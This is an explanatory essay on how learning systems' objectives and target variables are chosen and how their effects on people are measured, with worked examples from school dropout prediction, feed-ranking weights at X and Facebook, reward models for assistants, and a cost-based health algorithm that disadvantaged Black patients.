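# How objectives for learning systems are chosen, and how their effects on people are measured

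## What is an objective, and what is an effect on people?

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written case by case. Its designers pick a quantity, called the objective, and a procedure called training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the program to make that quantity as large or as small as it can. Banks, hospitals and schools use learning systems to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a borrower will repay. Social media companies use them to rank posts, and the AI assistants that answer questions in ordinary language are also learning systems.

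An objective has to be something a computer can count, such as a click, a cost or a rating. Designers usually hope to give people something else, such as better health, more learning or a well-spent evening. Whether people get these benefits depends on the system's effect on them, which is the difference between what happens to them with the system in use and what would have happened without it.

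An invented example shows how something countable comes to stand in for the outcome people want. A school district wants more of its pupils to finish school, so it decides to find those most likely to leave early and have a counsellor meet them.

| Step | In the district | What people choose | What the computer calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | More pupils finish school | To pursue it, and to do so through counselling | Nothing |
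| Construct | A pupil's risk of not finishing | Which idea of risk matters | Nothing |
| Target variable | A recorded departure within four years of starting grade 9 | The event, the time limit, the coding rules | A yes or no for each past pupil |
| Loss function | A penalty for each prediction that misses the record | The formula | The average penalty, and the adjustments that lower it |
| Score | A number between 0 and 1 for each current pupil | Which facts about pupils to use | The number |
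| Decision | A counsellor meets a pupil or does not | The cut-off, whom to meet, what to offer | At most a ranked list |
| Outcome | The pupil finishes or leaves, and fares well or badly afterwards | Pupils and families make choices of their own | Nothing |

### From a goal to a record

The computer does most of its work in the middle rows, and people do the work that comes before them. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to argue that people have to turn goals into prediction problems, and that critics who inspect only the finished model miss that work. In the district, the most important choice may well be the first one, which was to find individual pupils and counsel them. The same money could have paid for smaller classes, which require no prediction.

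A pupil's risk of not finishing is a construct, something designers care about but cannot observe directly. They can only infer it from things they can observe, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) stress in *Measurement and Fairness* that every such inference rests on assumptions. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend on what the police do, so this definition counts people who reoffend unnoticed as successes and innocent people who are arrested as reoffenders.

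The district needs an equivalent of the arrest, a recorded quantity that its model learns to predict. This quantity is called the target variable, and it is also a proxy because it stands in for something else. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave data scientists in education nearly the same task as an exercise, with four recorded events to choose from: dropping out, a final-year average of C-minus or lower, a suspension or expulsion, and course completion. Models that predict suspensions and models that predict poor marks would presumably send counsellors to different pupils, though a school could label both groups "at risk".

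Even the number of dropouts depends on how "dropping out" is defined. According to *Annual Dropout Rate vs. Cohort Graduation Rate*, the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education counts a pupil who leaves between July and the following June as a dropout only if the pupil has not returned, graduated or earned an equivalent credential by 1 October. Before 1993 the department also counted those who returned, so a pupil who leaves in March and is back in September is a dropout under the old rule but not the new one. A pupil who stays in school but needs a fifth year counts as a non-graduate in the four-year graduation rate.

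Schools must also decide how to record pupils who stop coming. The National Research Council warned in *Decisions Required to Compute the Indicators* (2011) that schools may record these pupils as transfers without knowing where they went. When Massachusetts began to require proof of transfers within the state and to count unproven ones as dropouts, its dropout rate rose by half a percent in the first year. *Trends in High School Dropout and Completion Rates in the United States*, published by the federal education statistics centre (NCES), lists other differences between states, including when a cohort begins, whether summer graduates are on time and what counts as a regular diploma. A district that buys a model from another state may therefore get predictions of a slightly different event.

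### From a record to a pupil's life

Suppose the district holds files on 10,000 former pupils, showing their attendance, their marks and whether each one left. The model starts with more or less arbitrary internal numbers and gives every former pupil a probability of leaving, *p*. A loss function is the formula that turns each of these predictions into a penalty. In one common version, the penalty is −ln *p* if the record shows a departure and −ln(1 − *p*) if it shows none. For a pupil who left, the penalty is 0.22 for a prediction of 0.8 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. Training adjusts the internal numbers to reduce the average penalty over all 10,000 pupils. That average is the objective, and its formula contains no term for counselling or for whether anybody was better off. Training to an objective means favouring whatever changes improve that number.

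Each of this year's 2,000 ninth-graders now gets a score. The counsellors have time for 100 meetings, so the district sets the cut-off where 100 pupils score above it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a cut-off may come from a budget, as here, or from weighing missed cases against false alarms. The counsellor can't tell from a score of 0.62 what to offer, such as tutoring or a call to the parents. She can also disregard the score. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers had a tool that suggested an employment programme for each jobseeker, and they largely ignored the suggestions.

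The outcome is what happens to the pupil as a result, and the files will hold only some of it. They will show that he earned a diploma, but probably not that he felt ashamed to find himself on the counsellor's list.

### Feeds and assistants

On a social media feed, the objective has two layers. A model learns from past behaviour to predict what a user will do with each post, and a formula then combines the predictions into one number by which the feed sorts the posts. In the description of its For You feed that X (2026) published with its code, the predicted actions include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on a post, and also blocking, muting or reporting. The formula is

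final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action),

with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, separate the two layers neatly: estimating the probabilities is forecasting, whereas setting the weights is a judgment by the platform about what each reaction is worth.

That judgment can change which post ranks higher even when the forecasts of what the user will do stay the same. In the 2023 weights that Li and Gao report, a reply counted 13.5 and a like 0.5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.185, and a post with chances of 20% and 0.5% would score 0.168, so the first would rank higher. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the like weight stayed at 0.5, the scores would become 0.100 and 0.125, and the second post would rank higher.

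Developers usually begin training a language-model assistant with a different objective, predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This produces fluent text but not necessarily helpful answers, so developers commonly add a stage in which people compare or rate answers. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training adjusts the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The objective in this stage is a rater's predicted approval. The rater may be a contractor who picks the better of two answers about back pain and is never affected by the advice.

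### The numbers on the way to a launch

Data scientists use the average loss to train a model, but they often compare finished models with another measure, computed on records kept out of training. A common choice is the AU-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pupil who left has a higher score than a randomly chosen pupil who stayed. Random guessing would give an AU-ROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed used 0.7 as the threshold for going ahead with a project or dropping it.

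Such a figure is a model metric, a score computed from the system's own outputs and data, so errors in the data affect it too. Passi and Barocas point to the case in which the same faulty process produced the labels for both training and testing. If one of the district's schools records pupils who stopped attending as transfers, the model learns that pupils like these do not drop out and gives low scores to similar pupils later. The test labels contain the same error, so the test counts those low scores as correct and the AU-ROC may look excellent.

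The decision to launch can rest on yet another number, which large platforms usually get from an A/B test, where a random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) reports that, over two launches of a new component that finds videos for TikTok's feed, engagement with the category of content it served rose by 4.1484% and general engagement by 0.0111%. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, a ranking change described in *AgentX* (2026) was meant to raise watch time while keeping a set of guardrails stable. Guardrails are measures of user experience that are not supposed to get worse, and they protect only against harms that someone thought to measure. Longer watch time also doesn't show whether the person slept enough or was glad of the evening, which are outcomes in the sense that matters here.

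### Whose outcomes?

A learning system can affect three groups of people: its users, the people it is used to make decisions about, and third parties. In the district, the counsellor is the user. She opens the list, and the software company will ask her whether she likes it. The decisions are about the pupil, who may never learn that a score exists. A classmate who loses his usual hour with the counsellor because she is now busy with the list is a third party.

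This split between the user and the person decided about is normal in institutions. Liu and colleagues have in mind users who are teachers, doctors and caseworkers. These users are far fewer than the people they decide about, and they can act on a recommendation, while those people can only respond, appeal or contest it. A counsellor's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that pupils gain anything.

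The user of a feed or an assistant is often the person whose welfare is most directly at stake, but these systems can also affect people who don't use them. A feed that helps to elect a government, for example, affects voters who have never opened the app. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how the EU's Digital Services Act addresses such wider effects. The act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and mitigate the risks they create for elections, public health and minors, among other things, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks.

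### Why a good score is not an effect

Suppose the district's scores turn out to be accurate. Of the 100 pupils at the top of the list, all of whom met a counsellor, 40 leave school. Of the other 1,900, only 95 leave, or 5%. The scores are closely related to who leaves, but these figures don't show whether the meetings helped. Without them, perhaps 50 of the 100 would have left, which would mean the meetings helped, or 40, which would mean they made no difference overall, or 35, if the meetings discouraged some pupils. Comparing pupils who had a meeting with pupils who had none would make counselling look very harmful, because the district chose pupils who were likely to leave. If it had invited volunteers instead, the comparison would probably make counselling look better than it is, because pupils who volunteer for meetings tend to be keener on school.

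Each pupil has two possible outcomes but lives through only one. *Y*(1) is the pupil's outcome with the meeting, and *Y*(0) is the outcome without it. The treatment effect for that pupil is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but nobody ever sees both terms. We can still estimate the average of this difference over a group, most dependably with a randomised experiment. The district takes the 200 pupils with the highest scores and draws lots to choose 100 who get a meeting. Because chance alone decides who gets one, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things that aren't on file, such as trouble at home. If 76 pupils finish in the group with meetings and 70 in the other, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points.

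This estimate is uncertain because the groups are small. Even if the meetings did nothing, chance would produce a gap of six or more in either direction over a third of the time. The district would need about 850 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. The lottery also tests only the meetings, not the scores. To find out what the scores add, the district would have to choose schools at random, give their counsellors the list, and let counsellors at the other schools pick pupils as they always have.

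Results from real systems differ. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, and an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system that suggested weak or no effects. The Georgia State trial measured the effect of the whole programme, including the advice, so it cannot show how much the data contributed.

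Two gaps separate a system's objective from the good of the people it affects. The first is between the measure and the construct it stands for. A recorded departure is not quite the same as failing to finish school, watch time is not the same as enjoyment, and pursuing the measure hard can widen the gap (Goodhart's law). The second is between prediction and effect. Attendance may predict very well who will leave without showing whether the cause is illness, money or bullying, and *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) argues mathematically that the best measurements for predicting an outcome are almost never the best for choosing what to do about it. Closing one gap does not close the other. TikTok's A/B test finds a real effect, because users were given the new version at random, but the effect is on engagement. A district with flawless records of who finished school would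 be measuring the right outcome, but it still would not know whether the counsellor had made any difference.

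## How do designers turn a goal into something a system can learn?

Handbooks for data projects put the goal first. The most widely adopted one, CRISP-DM, begins with a "business understanding" phase, in which a team finds out what an organisation wants and turns it into a prediction problem. Passi and Barocas complain that the handbook hardly explains how to turn a goal into a prediction problem. In the project they followed, the team kept changing the goal to fit the data it had.

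### From a good lead to a credit score

One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company from June to November 2017. A subsidiary, which the researchers call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads, so that dealers would keep buying them.

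Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the applicant's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Since dealers have different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. A model can learn that only from past approvals. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and they had little reason to.

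The analysts knew that credit scores count for a lot in these approvals, so the team turned to them. American law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. It did have approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, but its suppliers divided the scale differently, so one might report 476–525 and another 451–500. Market research and trade wisdom held that approval became much more likely above 500, so the team redefined the problem as predicting whether a person's score was above that threshold. Most of the overlaps between ranges no longer mattered, but the 476–525 range still included people on both sides of the threshold, and the models could separate them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data didn't help. The team couldn't tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it, and decided not to buy it. Two months later the company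 halted the project.

If the project had gone ahead, the choice of target would have mattered a lot to applicants. With matching, CarCorp could still have sent someone with a credit score of 480 to a dealer who had approved similar people before, whereas under the credit-score version it might not have offered that person to any dealer. But matching would also have reproduced any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer, and they report that the team never explicitly debated the question.

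A business analyst later blamed the last model's failure on the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons. The analyst may well be right, but that explanation doesn't answer the original question of whether CarCorp could have found better leads.

### Making do with the data at hand

Data scientists outside CarCorp describe similar detours. In late 2023, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each about how they had chosen target variables in past projects. The researchers call this process "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for building things from whatever materials are available.

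The data scientists cared about validity, meaning whether the target captures the construct. They also wanted a target that a model could predict well, that they could explain and maintain, that would work at another school or hospital, and that wasn't too expensive to collect. When these criteria conflicted, they often compromised on validity. Several people had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, but none had an equivalent for validity. Guerdan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because performance is a single number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence.

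Many projects began with a definition of success borrowed from earlier work. One team built a tool that graded school essays from 1 to 6 and used the field's usual metric, which measures agreement with human graders and penalises large disagreements most. The version that scored best on this metric almost never awarded a 6, presumably because a middling grade is rarely far wrong. Some pupils rewrote an essay as many as 60 times trying to get a perfect score. The team eventually replaced the metric, accepting some loss of accuracy to keep the top grade attainable.

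When a target proves hard to predict, a team can choose another. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease, got poor results and switched to kidney function. Kidney function was closely related to the blood and other biological measurements in the data, but the measurements used as inputs overlapped with the definition of the outcome. A good score might therefore have shown little more than that the model could recover part of its own input. The researcher accepted the overlap because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

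Another option is to combine several records. One data scientist wanted to measure the work ethic of first-year college students, and reasoned that hard-working students get better grades than their test scores would suggest. She defined

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores.

One measure of work ethic subtracts a student's predicted grade average from their actual average, so a student with an average of 3.0 and a predicted average of 3.5 would get −0.5. Some evidence supported the measure. Students with low values were more willing to copy homework in one class, and the predictions also matched who stayed in college and graduated. But a student who was ill or worked nights could also fall short of the predicted average despite having a strong work ethic.

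A combined target also needs weights, which rarely have a single correct setting. *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built to show people this. Users define a "good employee" by moving sliders that set how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint should count. The program applies the weights to real people's cognitive test results, labels some of the high scorers "good" and trains a hiring model on the labels. Each user does this twice, and the two models often select groups that differ sharply in gender, age, education or nationality. The simulator doesn't use labels from real employers, so it can't show how large such differences are in actual hiring.

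Measures that combine several outcomes can be hard to defend inside a company. One data scientist built such a measure for student engagement, but engineers and product managers doubted it when it indicated that a new product feature hadn't helped. The data scientist found single outcomes easier to justify because colleagues regarded them as "hard data".

Designers sometimes have to correct the basic records before a system can learn from them. A data scientist who worked with veterinary files went through 20 to 30 rounds with clinicians to settle which entries meant that an animal had a given disease, and stopped when about 10% of the diseases were still mislabelled. Another data scientist abandoned a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests quite accurately, because doctors had ordered the tests only for patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to use the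 model on everyone who came in. The accuracy figure didn't reveal this problem, which the data scientist found by asking how patients had got into the data.

The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, and the participants described their own projects. Their accounts show how teams can make such choices, but not how often they settle for a poor target.

### What happens when accuracy comes first

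Training a model used to take so long that a team could try only a few targets. Software can now train and test a model in moments. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment on how this speed affects the choice of target. The researchers gave 48 students with some training in machine learning a survey about university life during the Covid-19 pandemic. The students had to define two targets, one for a model that would identify people whose academic performance had suffered and one for a model that would identify people whose mental health had suffered.

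For each task, students could pick one of ten yes-or-no survey items as the target, or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets (10 single items and 45 pairs). The researchers had chosen the items so that the most relevant targets were not the easiest to predict. When a student tried a target, the software trained a model to predict it and displayed the model's sensitivity, the share of people with a "yes" on that target whom the model correctly identified.

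The software came in four versions, and each student used two of them. One version offered no recommendations, and the other three ranked the targets by relevance, by model performance, or by both. The software estimated relevance by using a language model to compare the wording of each target with that of the goal. The combined ranking put a target at the top if no other target beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other.

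Students who saw the performance ranking or no ranking chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant than those chosen with either of the rankings that included relevance. The gaps in relevance were large, at more than one standard deviation. Students who saw no ranking began, on average, with relevant targets and drifted towards better-performing ones, so quick feedback on performance seems to have been enough to draw them away from relevant targets. They apparently didn't notice, since students rated their final choices "moderately relevant" whichever version they had used.

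It is less clear whether a performance ranking also saves time. In an earlier experiment reported under the same title, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) tested 20 students, who found it easier to decide when the software put the best-performing targets first. However, their targets covered only 45% of the relevant themes, compared with 57% when they led the search themselves. In the 2026 experiment, the version that ranked by both criteria was the quickest, averaging 286 seconds compared with 402 with no recommendations, but even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

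The researchers measured relevance with the same language-model score that some of the students had seen on screen, so those students would be expected to do well on it. To check the relevance result, the researchers also had every student judge which target was more relevant in each of 30 pairs, and they calculated a second relevance score from these judgments. The pattern was the same. A more serious limit is that the participants were students, and a doctor choosing a target for her own clinic might be less impressed by a high sensitivity.

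### Learning a reward from choices

To get scores out of those paired judgments, Guo and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in statistics. Developers of AI assistants commonly use the same formula to train a reward model, the second model that predicts which answers people will approve of. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

P(a rater prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

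Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change either answer's chance.

Developers collect many such choices and train the reward model on them with the same logarithmic penalty as the school district's model, applied to the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. After enough comparisons, it can score answers that no person has rated, and those scores can guide the assistant's training.

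The meaning of the score depends on the instructions given to raters. Suppose a user asks about her back pain. Answer *a* is warm and tells her not to worry, while answer *b* lists the symptoms that should send her to a doctor. If raters are told to choose the answer the user would enjoy more, perhaps 73 in 100 choose *a*, which then scores about 1 point higher than *b*. If they are told to choose the more medically useful answer, perhaps only 30 choose *a*, which then scores lower by ln(70/30), or 0.85. Training on these scores would push the assistant toward reassurance in the first case and toward listing warning signs in the second, even though the formula and the answers are the same.

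The formula also does not show why a vote was split. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a long one, the short answer's score is 0.85 higher. The difference would be the same whether everyone mildly preferred short answers or 70 people always wanted short ones and 30 always wanted long ones. In the second case, an assistant trained with one score for everyone would learn to give short answers, which would disappoint the same 30 people each time.

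### Setting the weights of a feed

On a feed, designers usually set the exchange rate between reactions themselves. In the weighted sum that ranks the posts, let *w*ᵢ be the weight of action *i*, and P_A and P_B the predicted chances for two posts. Post A then ranks above post B exactly when

Σ *w*ᵢ × (P_A(action *i*) − P_B(action *i*)) > 0.

Doubling every weight doesn't change the order of the posts, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Here are two invented posts on a feed where a like counts 1 and the only other action is an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face.

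| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Score if a reaction counts 5 | Score if a reaction counts 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.150 | 0.115 |
| Quarrel about parking | 4% | 3% | 0.190 | 0.085 |

The photo is ahead by 6 percentage points on likes and behind by 2 on reactions, so the order flips when one reaction is worth more than three likes.

Some weights convert between quite different units. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent blog post about the code that X published, a like has a weight of 0.5 and each second of predicted viewing has a weight of 0.004. A like predicted with certainty would then add as much to the score as 125 seconds of predicted viewing. The post also lists five adjustments that the code makes after the sum, so the weights alone don't determine the order.

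Designers also revise the weights often. Twitter (now X) had already updated its released formula once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute analysed it. The institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback such as "not interested", because it let users improve their feeds by telling the system what they didn't want.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known change of this kind began in late 2017, when Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, which was a problem for its business. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* draws on internal documents to describe the company's response that December, a plan for a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" that gave points to likes, comments and other actions. When Facebook introduced the term to the public in January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,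 presented the change as a way to favour personal connection, according to Gizmodo. The two reasons are compatible, since people who feel closer to their friends may well comment more. But people also comment when they are furious, and a count of comments includes both kinds.

Some of the weights were older than the new metric. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported from internal documents that since 2017 the ranking formula had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The company theorized that posts with many reactions kept users engaged. Nieman Lab (2021) adds that Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression than a like would suggest. That inference seems reasonable, though the user may not have welcomed the impression.

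In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral and that this encouraged publishers to make more of it. He blamed the new metric. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe his example, a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's pieces on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers.

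His email is one publisher's observation, and he could not see what would have happened under the old formula. Nieman Lab cites a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. It also cites a 2017 report, from before the new metric, which found that highly political publishers were already especially good at making their readers angry. So the change may have strengthened an existing pattern.

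A Facebook employee also warned in an internal document that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. In November 2019, an internal study found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on low-quality civic news, civic misinformation and health misinformation than on other civic and health content. The study gave the company a reason to stop treating every reaction as a good sign, but it didn't measure how much misinformation people saw because of the weight given to reactions.

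Facebook was slow to reduce the weight it gave to reactions. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that staff proposed a cut in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. An employee wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, and that the company would not try to distinguish between different reactions and the emotions behind them. In 2020 the company cut the weight of a reaction to one and a half likes, which would be enough to put the holiday photo back above the parking quarrel. From that spring, points for predicted shares and interactions may also have counted for less on health and civic posts, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter's summary of the leaked documents.

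Later still, Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and engagement didn't change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of the newspaper's findings. If that is right, the extra points for anger were by then not increasing engagement, which had been the reason for giving them.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, replied that any optimisation will get "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. His answer fits spam and clickbait, where outsiders game the formula, better than it fits Peretti's complaint, because BuzzFeed's readers were just arguing and the formula gave points for that.

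Meta, Facebook's parent company, says that its feed ranking uses more than 100 prediction models and that no single prediction perfectly measures a post's value to the user. Some of the models use surveys that ask people whether a post was "worth your time". Another predicts whether a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, which Meta defines as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time on it.

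## How can one tell whether a measure stands for what matters?

Meta's definition of a meaningful interaction specifies what its engineers should count, but no definition can show that the people involved found those interactions meaningful. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) argues more generally that researchers have to demonstrate that a measure behaves as it should, rising and falling with related things and staying distinct from unrelated ones. Social scientists have worked on such checks for decades because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and intelligence. Their methods, known as measurement theory, apply just as well to the target variable of a learning system.

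### From an idea to a number

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework with four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces numbers, such as instructions for raters or a trained classifier, and the measurements are those numbers.

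Their main example is the amount of text in a language model's answers that demeans social groups. As a background concept, "demeaning" covers every group and every kind of slight. To systematise it, designers choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list patterns of language that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They also decide how to score an answer, in this case by counting how many times these patterns occur in it.

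To build the instrument, the designers first choose annotators. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how such remarks feel, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The designers also write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies to find ambiguities. If the annotators find 12 occurrences in a sample of 1,000 answers, the measurement is 12 per 1,000, and it applies only to the kinds of requests that produced those answers.

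Keeping the definition separate from the instrument helps a team see what to fix. If the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the definition is wrong, and more careful annotators won't help. A bug that drops one pattern from the total can be fixed without changing the definition.

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only broad definitions of a stereotype. Each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype, and the scores mix their answers.

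### Putting a measure to the test

A construct has no known correct values to check a measure against, so designers have to gather several kinds of evidence about whether the measure is valid. The table gives a test of each kind for the count of demeaning text.

| Kind of validity | Question | A test a designer could run |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the results look plausible? | Show a colleague the list of patterns and the highest-scoring answers |
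| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Ask members of the chosen groups what the list leaves out |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare the counts with those of a validated classifier for the same patterns |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Check whether answers that are merely hostile or gloomy also score high |
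| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | See whether the scores predict which requests mentioned one of the groups |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Block high-scoring answers in a trial and read what disappeared |

The content test might show that the designers had overlooked that people with disabilities find it demeaning to be called "inspirational". The consequential test might show that the filter keeps people from getting help writing about prejudice in their own lives. Wallach and colleagues also list hypothesis validity, which is whether the measurements support something already known about the construct, for instance that demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints.

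A measure can seem sound and still fail the discriminant test. Wallach and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that some measurements of mathematical reasoning rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, though skill at reasoning shouldn't depend on that frequency.

However, a measure can pass the convergent test and still be flawed. Jacobs and Wallach expect that scores from COMPAS, a tool American courts use to score the risk of reoffending, would agree with those from other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. That agreement would only show that the tools share a flaw.

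A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other facts that should be related to the construct but were not used in the measure. This is easy to confuse with a model's accuracy, which is how well the model predicts its own target variable in new records. Guerdan and colleagues observe that data scientists who estimate poverty from satellite images often describe the task as "predicting" poverty rather than measuring it, which draws attention to predictive performance and away from whether the target captures poverty.

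A measure's validity is a matter of degree, and evidence gathered for one use may not carry over to another. Wallach and colleagues want stronger evidence where the stakes are higher, but they admit that nobody can say definitively how much is enough.

A measure can be reliable without being valid. A reliable measure repeatedly gives the same result if the construct hasn't changed. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy every morning is reliable, but its readings are wrong. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model that rated him on changes in his pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score probably wasn't measuring his teaching.

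Repeating a measurement is an easy first check. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges of other systems' output, also treats reliability as the stability of scores over time. A designer who has a language model count the demeaning passages in a set of answers could have it count them again a month later and compare the results.

Random errors can also do harm. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every label from a human rater as reflecting both the property being measured and the rater's own circumstances. It also cites research showing that a model trained on faulty labels can be systematically wrong even when the errors in those labels are random.

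### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known failure of this kind came to light in 2019. American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates at the time, health systems and insurers applied such software to roughly 200 million people a year.

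Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. They obtained the scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

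The aim was to find the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most. Need is also hard to observe, so the algorithm's makers chose cost as the target variable. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. Its inputs did not include race. Cost was a common choice, and the Society of Actuaries also used accuracy in predicting cost to evaluate ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

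Black and white patients given the same score by the algorithm went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A team that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no cause for concern.

Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same scores. They had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

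The explanation is that the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, but a patient may still live far from a clinic, be unable to leave work, distrust doctors or meet prejudice from them. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss all of these as likely causes, though they can't tell from their data how much each one matters. Whatever the mix, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately must reproduce the spending gap, so improving its accuracy on cost would not have removed the fault.

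To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, repeating this until the patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured health by the number of chronic conditions and covered only automatic identification. Doctors also helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

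The researchers then trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different target variable, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
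| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, and none does badly on the other two. A designer could defend any of the three as a guide to who needs help. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group is nearly twice as high in the last row as in the first.

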